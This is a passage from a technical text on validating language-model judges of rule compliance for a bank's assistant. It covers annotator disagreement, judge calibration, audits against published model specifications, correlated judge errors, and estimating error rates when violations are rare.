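Suppose one judge gives the share-fund reply a 0.6 probability of violation and another gives it 0.99. Against the majority label, "violation", the confident judge has much the better Brier score, 0.0001 to 0.16. The order reverses if the bank scores each judge against all ten answers and averages the results. With $s$ for the share of annotators who see a violation and $p$ for the judge's probability, that average is

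$$s(1-p)^2+(1-s)p^2=(p-s)^2+s(1-s)$$

which gives 0.24 for the judge that said 0.6 and 0.39 for the one that said 0.99. The last term, 0.24 here, is the disagreement among the officers, and no judge can reduce it. Dropping it leaves the Brier score against the share, $(p-s)^2$.

Cross-entropy is another common measure:

$$-s\ln p-(1-s)\ln(1-p)$$

The cross-entropy between the human shares and the judge's probabilities is lowest when the judge's probability $p$ equals the human share $s$. Subtracting that minimum gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human shares to the judge's probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, so it is the same in either direction and never infinite. For two verdicts, the total variation distance is $\lvert p-s\rvert$.

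| Measure (lower is better) | Judge says 0.60 | Judge says 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score against the majority label | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score against individual answers | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Brier score against the share | 0 | 0.15 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.67 | 1.85 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0 | 1.18 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.14 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.39 |

The judge that gave 0.6 scores better on all the soft-label measures, but they penalize extreme probabilities differently. If the confident judge had given 0.999, its cross-entropy would rise from 1.85 to 2.76, while its Brier score against the share would hardly change. Cross-entropy therefore suits a bank where verdicts stated with near certainty are a concern, though one careless annotator can have a large effect on the score.

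The total variation distance needs several annotators per case. With only one, the share is always 0 or 1, and the expected distance is 0.48 for the judge that gave 0.6 and 0.40 for the one that gave 0.99. The measure would therefore reward overconfidence. The Brier score and cross-entropy are proper scores, so they still rank the judges correctly on average, even with one annotator.

### Calibration when there is no single right answer

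Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, tested what happens to the expected calibration error (ECE) when annotators disagree. They used about 1,500 sentence pairs, each with 100 human labels saying whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The dataset's builders had chosen pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators agreed.

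An imaginary "oracle" that models human opinion perfectly, reporting the exact share of annotators who chose each label, had an ECE of 0.25. It always picks the majority label, so its accuracy was 1, but its average confidence was 0.75, which made it look underconfident. RoBERTa, a small language model trained for this task, had a better ECE of 0.14, although it was right on only 74% of the pairs.

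Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average total variation distance between its predicted probabilities and the shares of people choosing each label fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, RoBERTa made fewer very bad predictions and fewer nearly exact ones. Baan and colleagues therefore compare the model with people case by case. They measure this distance, check whether the model ranks the labels in the same order as people do, and check whether its probabilities are spread as widely as people's choices.

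Their title is too strong if the bank wants to predict the majority. If 60% of all officers would call the share-fund reply a violation, an officer picked at random will do so with probability 0.6, but a randomly picked panel of 101 will have a majority for "violation" with probability 0.98. The judge that gave 0.99 is therefore badly overconfident about one officer's verdict but nearly right about the panel's. The oracle did poorly on ECE because its probabilities were for one officer's verdict, while the labels were majority verdicts. The bank can have its judge predict either, provided that it calibrates the judge on labels of the same kind.

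### What a forced choice hides

Even the full set of votes can be misleading, because annotators usually have to pick one answer. Guerdan and colleagues compare this forced choice with response sets, in which each annotator selects every answer they consider reasonable.

Suppose 30% of the officers consider only "violation" reasonable, 20% consider only "compliant" reasonable, and 50% would accept either. If the last group picks "violation" 60% of the time when forced to choose, the bank sees 60% of votes for "violation". It would see the same result if 60% of officers accepted only "violation" and 40% only "compliant", even though the officers would then disagree much more sharply.

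An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), breaks the observed votes into three parts:

$$O=F\,(E\,\theta^{*})$$

Here $\theta^{*}$ holds the shares of people with each response set when they read carefully, $E$ adds careless errors, $F$ describes how people choose when they must pick one answer, and $O$ holds the resulting votes. In the bank's example, if 10% of officers report a wrong response set, divided equally between the other two, the vote for "violation" falls only from 60% to 59%. If the officers who would accept either answer instead chose "violation" 20% of the time, the vote would drop to 40% and the majority label would flip, although nobody had changed their reading of the rule.

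The paper proves that forced choices can't reveal the response sets, even without careless errors, unless the task offers an option for each possible set. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" is enough if the instructions reserve it for cases where both answers are reasonable. The model makes the simplifying assumption that everyone has the same error rates and the same habits when forced to choose.

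These habits can lead the bank to choose the wrong judge. Suppose one judge considers both answers reasonable but says "compliant" when forced to choose, while another considers only "violation" reasonable. Only the second matches the majority. But 80% of the officers accept "violation" and 70% accept "compliant", so the first judge has the lower mean squared error against these shares, 0.065 compared with 0.265.

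Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice labels gave results up to 31% worse than choosing one by response sets. In one illustration on the code page, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth by agreement with forced-choice labels. The loss should be smaller for a precise rule, because the tasks include properties such as helpfulness and relevance, where several answers are often defensible.

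To turn response sets into decisions, the bank sets a cut-off on the proportion of people who consider "violation" a reasonable answer. With a cut-off of one half, the share-fund reply counts as a violation because 80% accept that answer. The cut-off is a policy choice about how many people must accept a reading, and it is separate from the threshold based on the consequences of error.

Simulations in the earlier version suggest how to spend a labelling budget. Collecting three ratings per case instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. One rating per case on a fully specified task worked as well as three on an underspecified one. Careless errors mattered less than forced choices, mainly because errors in the human ratings affect all the judges' scores alike.

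A bank of cases that already has forced-choice labels doesn't need to be relabeled from scratch. According to lguerdan, about 100 cases with both forced-choice and response-set ratings are enough to reconstruct the response sets reasonably well. If those ratings aren't available, the page recommends comparing judges by Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### When experts and the crowd differ

Annotators who agree with each other can still disagree with the people who wrote the rule. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 chatbot conversations. The 16 questions covered harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations such as promoting brands or celebrities.

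After 19 raters were removed for working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, the other 104 still disagreed often. Of their 36,400 overall ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". An overall rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question, so one mistaken "yes" could make the whole rating "unsafe".

Each conversation was also labelled by one of the safety experts who define rating guidelines, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the expert said "safe" and the crowd said "unsafe". A judge that reproduced the crowd's majority label perfectly would therefore match the experts only 66% of the time, and it would miss many conversations that the experts considered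 unsafe.

More crowd workers would not close that gap between the crowd and the experts. The experts are more likely to be right about whether a conversation breaks the company's policy, but the crowd may be better at judging what users find unsafe. People wrote these conversations to provoke bad answers, so disagreement is presumably less common in ordinary use.

### Comparing the judge with one more annotator

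When no authoritative label exists, one option is to test whether the judge could replace one of a bank's annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for this, which needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 cases.

The test leaves out one officer at a time. On each case, it compares how many of the remaining officers agree with the judge and how many agree with the officer left out. Let $\rho^f$ be the share of cases on which the judge does at least as well, and $\rho^h$ the share on which the officer does. The judge beats that officer if the data show, with statistical significance, that

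$$\rho^f>\rho^h-\varepsilon$$

The judge passes if it beats at least half the officers, after a correction for multiple tests. The margin $\varepsilon$ reflects the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, so a judge can pass while doing somewhat worse than the experts it would replace.

The study tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. For nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o passed at rating the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, although it matched the expert majority on only 63% of items. It failed at comparing chatbot conversations, where it matched the majority on 68%. Passing depends on how a judge compares with particular annotators, so a judge can pass without being accurate.

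The test also favours the majority's reading. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal judge always gives the majority answer. On the share-fund reply, a judge that answers "violation" ties with each of the six officers who gave that answer and beats each of the four who didn't. The test doesn't use probabilities, so a judge that gives "violation" a probability of 0.6 gets the same result as one that gives it 0.99. If annotators disagree a lot, the judge will probably fail, which may alert the bank to unclear instructions. Calderon and colleagues also offer variants that take account of minority opinions or use a single expert as the standard.

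Less formal validations often compare figures that measure different things. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people labelled 30 responses for historical revisionism. On a chance-corrected scale, their agreement with one another was 0.560, while agreement between the majority verdict of the language-model judges and the human majority was 0.724. The paper presents this as evidence that the judges are a reliable proxy for people, but majority verdicts vary less than individual ones. If every case divided people 60 to 40, two random people would agree 52% of the time, while a judge that always gave the majority answer would agree with the majority 100% of the time.

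*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checks chatbot responses for violations of a written rubric, makes a fairer comparison between its judge and individual annotators. The judge agreed with single annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. These figures don't show whether the judge was less confident on cases where the annotators disagreed.

### Whether judges reproduce human splits

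In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this question on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. The models received the annotation guidelines and either estimated the share of annotators who would choose a label or predicted the most likely label ten times.

The study measured the average gap between predicted and actual shares, and whether the predicted variance, $p(1-p)$, rose and fell with the human variance. The variance measure shows whether a model can identify cases on which people disagree, but it can't distinguish a share of 0.4 from one of 0.6 because both have the same variance.

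The judge's written estimates of how annotators would divide were closer to the human shares than estimates from repeatedly sampling its answers in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen cases, and in 98.3% on cases where at least a third of annotators were in the minority. Agreement among samples is therefore a poor substitute for asking the judge how people would divide, although sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label.

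Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 models, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with chat models built on the same base models. The reasoning models were closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons on random cases, but in only 18% on cases that divided annotators. Asking the chat models to reason in writing helped in 70% of comparisons on the divided cases. Training on problems with a single right answer may teach a model to settle on one reading, though newer reasoning models may behave differently.

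Models seem to have difficulty with the same cases that people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed much less with a held-out annotator on texts that divided the other annotators, and that models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), most mismatches for most models occurred because the model answered "Unknown/Hard to Say" where a person had given a definite answer. Offering such an option may reveal uncertainty that a forced choice would hide.

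A model can also match the labels people choose without matching their uncertainty, as *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports for judgments of emotion. The paper proposes corrections to bring the models' distributions closer to people's. None of these tasks is rule compliance, though hate speech is the closest, so the bank would have to test its own judge on replies that several officers had labelled.

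### What to do with a borderline case

One position is that the judge should predict the split and report 0.6 for the share-fund reply. This suits a bank that wants to know how its officers would vote or how often someone will contest a finding. But it counts every vote equally, including those of officers who missed a message or misread the rule.

Another view is that the judge should follow an authoritative reading, from the regulator or the bank's head of compliance. Suppose the head of compliance has ruled that telling customers what similar savers choose, next to a named product, is a recommendation. The share-fund reply then almost certainly breaks the rule as the bank applies it, and 0.95 may be a well-calibrated confidence even if four of ten officers still disagree. Their votes suggest that they don't know about the ruling or don't accept it, and neither is a reason to doubt the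 verdict. But the bank needs enough labels from the authority to check the judge, and the authority may be inconsistent too.

Abstention makes sense when the reviewer can add something, such as the missing messages or the authority to decide what the rule means. It does little when reviewers have a lasting disagreement. If the bank sends each reply to one officer picked at random, two identical replies will get different outcomes 48% of the time. The bank would do better to refer the question once to someone with authority and apply the answer to every similar reply.

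The bank can also rewrite the rule. lguerdan notes that better definitions reduce indeterminacy but often can't eliminate it for subjective properties. A rule that names the "similar savers" wording would settle how to judge the share-fund reply, but it might also prohibit an assistant from quoting a statistic the customer asked for. The officers would also have to relabel the affected cases in the calibration set, because their earlier labels apply to the old rule.

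For a binding rule, the authoritative reading is the best standard for the verdict, and the predicted split is worth reporting separately. If the share-fund reply has a violation probability of 0.95 and an expected vote of 60%, the bank would flag it, because 0.95 is above the cut-off of 0.7, and explain the ruling to its officers. If the bank used the 60% as the violation probability, it would refer the reply to a person, who might well be one of the four who disagree with the ruling.

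## Audits of models against published behavior specifications

Audits of AI models against their developers' published rules test rule compliance directly, while much of the evidence so far comes from tasks that only resemble it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. An auditor writes prompts that test such rules, collects a model's answers and has a language-model judge decide whether each answer complies. The share that complies is the model's compliance rate.

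Guo and Wolfe tested models with 596 prompts on 225 points in the Model Spec. Compliance rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was also the judge, and results like these depend on the judge as well as the model. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute rates too seriously, because the prompts don't reflect how important each situation is or how often it arises. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should report how closely their models follow their rules. Anthropic already reports that Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high on adherence to its constitution.

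### Three judges of the same 5,000 answers

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for cases where the rules conflict or are unclear. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write user requests that force a choice between the values in each pair. They also made versions of the requests that leaned towards one value or the other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph without caveats assuring the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

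Twelve models answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). Zhang and colleagues scored the twelve answers on that scale. A request counted as a hard case if the standard deviation of its scores was at least 1.5 for either value.

Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then acted as judges. Each read the whole Model Spec, a request and an answer from an OpenAI model, and labeled the answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". If "non-compliant" and "ambiguous" both count as flags, Claude flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. The last two columns below follow from these rates and the published agreement.

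| Judges | Agreement | Only the first flagged | Only the second flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and o3 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude and Gemini | 72.4% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| o3 and Gemini | 76.8% | 11.1% | 12.1% |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement among several raters exceeds chance. Here the average agreement between pairs, $\bar P$, is 0.72. The judges flagged 40% of answers on average, so two verdicts drawn at random would match with probability $P_e = 0.4^2+0.6^2 = 0.52$:

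$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.72-0.52}{1-0.52}\approx0.42$$

Zhang and colleagues call this moderate agreement. Gemini and o3 had almost the same flag rate but disagreed on nearly a quarter of the answers, so similar flag rates don't mean that two judges find the same violations.

Claude and o3 disagreed about a model's response to a user who asked for a bank's loan-underwriting algorithm. The model said it had no access to any such algorithm but gave a simplified example for educational purposes. Claude judged the response compliant. o3 called it financial advice and flagged it under the rule "Avoid regulated advice", because it had no disclaimer and didn't suggest consulting a qualified adviser. The verdict depends on whether an educational example counts as advice. In another case, about a science curriculum without evolution, Claude was stricter than o3.

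How an audit combines its judges' verdicts can matter more than which judge it uses. On the requests where OpenAI's models differed most, all five models' answers were flagged 9.7% of the time when a flag required a majority of judges, and 49.4% of the time when it required only one. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disputes between judges to different readings of the rules, not to oversights. That is plausible for cases chosen to be hard, but they had no human labels for the 5,000 answers to test it.

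### Strict and lenient judges

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts, 20 for each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution and Google's rules for its Sparrow chatbot. They argue that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own rules as judged by that same model. On this test, Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%.

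Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient judge and GPT-4.1 the strictest. Two judges' compliance rates for the same model and rules could differ by more than nine points. Both also slightly favoured their own answers. Changing the judge could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between Anthropic and OpenAI, although averaging over three judges gave similar scores. Google's last place is harder to attribute to the judge, because Google's judge was the most lenient.

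Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, used a wider range of rules. They extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including the Model Spec, Claude's constitution and financial rules such as the European Union's MiFID II. They tested 397 of these with four prompts each: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule.

Claude Opus 4.5 judged each answer "compliant", "marginal", "violation" or "not applicable". The first three count as 0, 0.5 and 1, and the average leaves out the last. With $\bar v_i$ for the average on rule $i$, and a weight $w_i$ of 5 for rules that say "must" and 1.5 for rules that say "should", the compliance score is

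$$1-\frac{\sum_i w_i\bar v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a model gets one of each verdict on a "must" rule and complies fully with a "should" rule. Its average on the first rule is 0.5, so its score is 1 − (5 × 0.5)/6.5, or about 0.62.

Rhodes and Singer then gave samples of the stored answers to two other judges. The table shows how the scores of four of the seven models changed.

| Model | Change with Gemini 3.7 Flash as judge | Change with GPT-5.4 as judge | Range over all three judges |
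|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.020 | −0.053 | 0.073 |
| GPT-4o | +0.090 | −0.093 | 0.183 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.109 | −0.107 | 0.216 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.087 | −0.154 | 0.154 |

The two new judges ranked the seven models identically, and the original judge's ranking differed only in the order of two models 0.02 apart. *EUDAIMONIA* also found that its ranking of 26 models hardly changed under two other judges (rank correlations of at least 0.96). Rhodes and Singer found no clear sign that the Claude judge favoured Claude models.

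This is less reassuring for the bank, which has to decide about individual replies. The new judges gave the same verdict as the original on about 84% of the Claude models' answers but only 64% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The differences in strictness also vary with the model being judged. As a judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash raised scores by 0.037 on average but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.087, so subtracting the average difference would move that score further from the original.

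### Which rules a judge can test

Many rules can't be tested on a single answer. Rhodes and Singer had three models vote on whether an AI assistant could comply with or break each of 1,003 obligations in one response or tool call. A majority voted yes for 489. The researchers later dropped 88 of those because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content.

One human expert reviewed 60 obligations without seeing the models' votes. The expert agreed with 23 of the 30 that the models had accepted, but would have kept 11 of the 30 that they had rejected. Among the accepted obligations, the expert agreed with 17 of 18 from AI developers' specifications and 4 of 6 from financial conduct rules, though these samples are very small.

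The models accepted 68% of the obligations in developers' specifications but only 25% of those in conduct regulation, which mostly sets requirements for firms. The FCA's suitability rule is also written for firms, so the bank had to restate it as a rule about what its assistant may say.

Restating a rule can introduce errors. The expert found that 53 of 56 extracted rules matched their source, but noted that some had lost a qualifying clause. A judge may then report a violation when a model correctly relied on the missing exception. If the bank's rule lost its exception for products that an adviser has already recommended, every judge could make the same confident mistake.

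### One cut-off for different judges

Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as violations, and o3 flagged 35.5% of the same answers. Many judges report probabilities close to 0 or 1 after reasoning, and the flag rate of such a judge is roughly its average probability of violation. If the judge is calibrated, that average should equal the true share of violations. So if Claude and o3 both reported probabilities that extreme, the average for at least one of them would be off by six points or more. A cut-off of 0.7 would give the bank a different mix of wrong flags and missed violations with each judge.

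The bank can use labelled replies to fit a separate correction and cut-off for each judge, but this won't make the judges agree. The answers that o3 flagged and Claude cleared made up 9.9% of the total. If Claude's cut-off were raised until it flagged only 35.5% of answers, the same share as o3, it would still clear all of these. Because the two judges would then flag equal numbers, Claude would also flag at least as many answers that o3 cleared, so they would disagree on at least 19% of all answers.

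Disagreement also limits how accurate the judges can be. When three judges split on an answer, two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of split answers is half the sum of the three pairs' disagreement rates, or 41.6%. If every answer has one correct verdict, at least one judge was wrong on each split answer, and the judges' average accuracy can't be above 86%. If they had reported an average confidence of 95%, they would have been overconfident by at least nine points.

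### Agreement on wrong verdicts

Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because all the judges can be wrong. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' cases, a user asked how to give CPR to a friend unconscious beside a pool. Three models gave instructions, and all three judges marked every answer non-compliant. Under the Model Spec's rule on preventing imminent harm, models should give a disclaimer and generic advice, and the judges applied the rule literally. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording, since giving CPR would serve its purpose. If compliance is judged by the rule's purpose, all three judges were wrong about every answer.

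Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors on pairs of answers with a known better one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, $\bar\rho$, was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

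$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}=\frac{3}{1+2\times0.56}\approx1.4$$

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training, the correlation was 0.60. The majority vote was right 68% of the time, while individual judges averaged 71%. Frontier judges shared fewer errors with small open models than with one another, so a mixed panel provided more independent evidence, but not always a more accurate majority.

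Suppose three judges at the bank are each right on 90% of replies. If their errors are independent, they are all right on 72.9% of replies and all wrong on 0.1%, so a unanimous verdict is correct 99.9% of the time. If their errors are correlated, so that they are all right on 83% and all wrong on 5%, a unanimous verdict is correct 94% of the time.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar shortfall with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and were scored against the majority label of 100 people. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges. Neither study tested rule compliance, but the CPR case shows how a badly worded rule can lead several judges to the same doubtful verdict.

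Models can agree closely when judging compliance with written norms. In *SciIntBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether models had respected research-integrity norms, and agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 answers (kappa 0.94). On requests that concealed their purpose, kappa fell to 0.85, and agreement with human annotators was also lowest. Zhang and colleagues reported only 0.42, probably in large part because they chose cases where principles conflict.

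### Missing human labels and confidence tests

*SciIntBench* had three people label about 1,000 answers. The audits against developers' specifications have much less to check their verdicts against. Guo and Wolfe had people label made-up answers to each prompt and used the labels to correct the scoring instructions, but they report no accuracy figure for the judge on real answers. Rhodes and Singer had an expert review the rules but not the verdicts.

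Ahmed and colleagues checked the judges' verdicts against those of three crowd workers, who each labelled 60 answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters beyond chance, was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02 for the three pairs of workers. Between workers and judges, it ranged from −0.09 to 0.34. They point out that kappa is low when nearly all answers are compliant, and that each worker agreed with the judges at least as well as with the other workers.

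Two people who each labeled a random 95% of answers compliant would agree about 90% of the time but have a kappa of about zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore warns against relying on raw agreement when one class dominates. Workers who hardly agreed on which answers were violations can't establish whether the judges identified the violations correctly.

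The judges in *SpecEval* gave a confidence score with every verdict, and Rhodes and Singer stored one too, but neither study reports whether verdicts with higher confidence were more often correct. Sixty reliable labels would have been too few for a precise answer. If a judge matched 54 of them, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 80% and 95%, and the uncertainty would be greater within each level of confidence.

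## Estimating error and calibration when violations are rare

Auditors write prompts that provoke violations, but violations may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose the bank's assistant gives 10,000 answers and 50 of them, or 0.5%, break the rule. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It catches 45 of the 50 violations and wrongly flags 199 of the 9,950 compliant answers, so only 18% of the 244 answers it flags break the rule.

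That 18% is the judge's precision. With $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for sensitivity and $f$ for the false positive rate:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

| Base rate | 50% | 8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the same judge | 98% | 80% | 18% | 4% |

Precision measured on a benchmark where half the cases are violations is a poor guide to precision in ordinary use, where violations are rare. For this reason, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors, reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%.

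The bank's judge is still useful, because a flagged answer is 37 times as likely to break the rule as an average one. A flagged answer has an 18% chance of being a violation. At the earlier costs (1 for a wrong flag, 9 for a missed violation and 0.3 for a referral), that falls between the cut-offs of 0.033 and 0.7, so the bank should send all 244 flagged answers to a person. The total cost is about 118, including the five missed violations, compared with 450 for passing every answer.

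### How the ECE and Brier score flatter a useless judge

A judge that gives every answer a 0.5% probability of violation, without reading any of them, has an ECE of zero, like Judge A in the earlier example. Its Brier score is 0.005 × 0.995, or about 0.005, which looks almost perfect. The table compares this judge with the bank's judge, which gives 0.99 to the answers it flags and 0.01 to the rest, and with the bank's judge after recalibration.

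| Judge | ECE | Brier score | Squared error on violations | Squared error on compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.005 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.99 | 0.00003 |
| Says 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.0201 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Recalibrated to 0.184 or 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0042 | 0.70 | 0.0007 |

The bank's judge has an ECE of 0.029, although it reports 99% confidence in its flags and 18% of them are correct. Flags make up 2.4% of its answers, so this 81-point gap adds only 0.02 to the ECE. The Brier score has a different fault, because it is four times as high (worse) for the judge that catches 90% of violations as for the one that reads nothing.

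Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026), in *MIRROR*, describe a classifier that checked 12,000 chest X-rays for 14 findings. It had an average Brier score of 0.045 and an ECE of 0.018. Always predicting each finding's frequency would have given an average Brier score of 0.047. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier never reported 11 of the 14 findings, although its scores ranked the images better than chance for all of them.

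A judge that flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5 may still give good probabilities. The bank's recalibrated judge never gives a probability above 0.184, so it would also flag nothing at 0.5. When referral isn't an option, the costs of error put the bank's threshold at 0.1, and at that threshold the judge flags all 244 answers.

### Measures that still inform

The recalibrated judge's Brier score is 16% lower than that of the constant prediction, which assigns the base rate to every case. This corresponds to a Brier skill score of 0.16. A skill score of zero or less would mean that the judge's probabilities are no better than always predicting the base rate.

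The bank can also compute the squared error separately for violations, $\alpha$, and for compliant answers, $\beta$. The ordinary Brier score combines them as

$$\text{Brier}=\pi\alpha+(1-\pi)\beta$$

At a base rate of 0.5%, the error on violations has a weight of only 1/200. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove that a measure built from these three quantities is unaffected by the base rate only if it depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ alone. In the table, the constant judge's error of 0.99 on violations makes its failure on them obvious.

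But the separate errors don't measure calibration. Recalibrating the bank's judge raised its error on violations from 0.10 to 0.70, because the calibrated probability for a flagged answer is only 0.184. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that clinical classifiers had much larger calibration errors on positive cases than on negative ones. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will show such a gap when positives are rare and cases are grouped by their true label.

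To check calibration where it affects decisions, the bank should compare the average predicted probability of a violation among flagged answers with the share that are violations. Here the two figures are 0.99 and 0.18. The second is the judge's precision, which the bank should report along with recall. AUROC can be high even when precision is low, because thousands of easy compliant answers raise it. This judge's AUROC is 0.94, even though about four in five of its flags are wrong. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) gives the same warning about models that predict rare medical events.

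### Probabilities from an enriched sample

A random sample of 500 answers would contain two or three violations, so the bank may instead build a calibration set in which half the answers are violations. Probabilities fitted to that set then need Elkan's correction for the base rate, which follows from Bayes' rule. The judge flags 90% of violations and 2% of compliant answers, so a flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.90/0.02, or 45.

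In the calibration set, the odds before the flag are 1 to 1, so a flag means odds of 45 to 1, or 98%. In ordinary use they are 1 to 199, so the odds after a flag are 45 to 199, or 18%. In general, with $p'$ for a probability fitted to the calibration set and $\pi'$ for the share of violations in it:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p'}{1-p'}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi'/(1-\pi')}$$

After this correction, a score of 0.99 on the balanced set becomes 0.33, and 0.999 becomes 0.83. The bank's cut-offs of 0.033 and 0.7 correspond to 0.87 and 0.998 on the balanced set. The bank therefore needs scores to be accurate very close to 1, where models' token probabilities tend to cluster.

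The correction assumes that only the base rate differs. If staff wrote blatant violations to fill the set, a flag will look more informative than it is. Training on rebalanced data can distort probabilities in a similar way. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports this for tree ensembles, an older kind of classifier, and tests Platt scaling and isotonic regression on separate data as remedies.

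If the bank chooses cases by the judge's own verdicts, it must instead weight them by how common each verdict is. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing whether AI agents stay within the agreed scope of a security test. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the runs in which no automatic check had already proved a violation. An expert then labelled 50 runs it had flagged and 50 it had cleared, rejecting 14 of the flags and finding no missed violations. The unweighted counts give a specificity of 50/64, or 78%. But the judge had flagged only 27% of the runs it judged, and weighting the two groups accordingly gives 90.5%.

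The judge's measured sensitivity of 100% is uncertain because it relies on a sample of only 50 cleared runs. Finding no violations in that sample is compatible with a violation rate of up to 6% among all cleared runs, and at 6% the judge's sensitivity would be about 82%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The bank may want to know how common violations are, rather than which answers break the rule. The share of answers flagged, $q$, consists of caught violations and false flags:

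$$q=\pi r+(1-\pi)f\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi=\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

Epidemiologists know the solution for $\pi$ as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. The bank's judge flags 2.44% of answers, and (0.0244 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) gives back the true 0.5%. The result changes drastically if the bank has slightly misjudged the false positive rate:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false positive rate | Estimated base rate |
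|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.0% | 0.50% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 1.06% |
| 90% | 2.5% | −0.07% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 0.56% |

An error of half a percentage point in the assumed false positive rate doubles the estimated violation rate or makes it negative, while an error of ten points in the assumed sensitivity barely changes it. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) show for a related estimator that a small error in sensitivity causes $\pi/(1-\pi)$ times as much bias as an equal error in the false positive rate. At the bank, this ratio is 1/199. Measuring a 2% false positive rate to within half a point takes about 3,000 labelled compliant answers.

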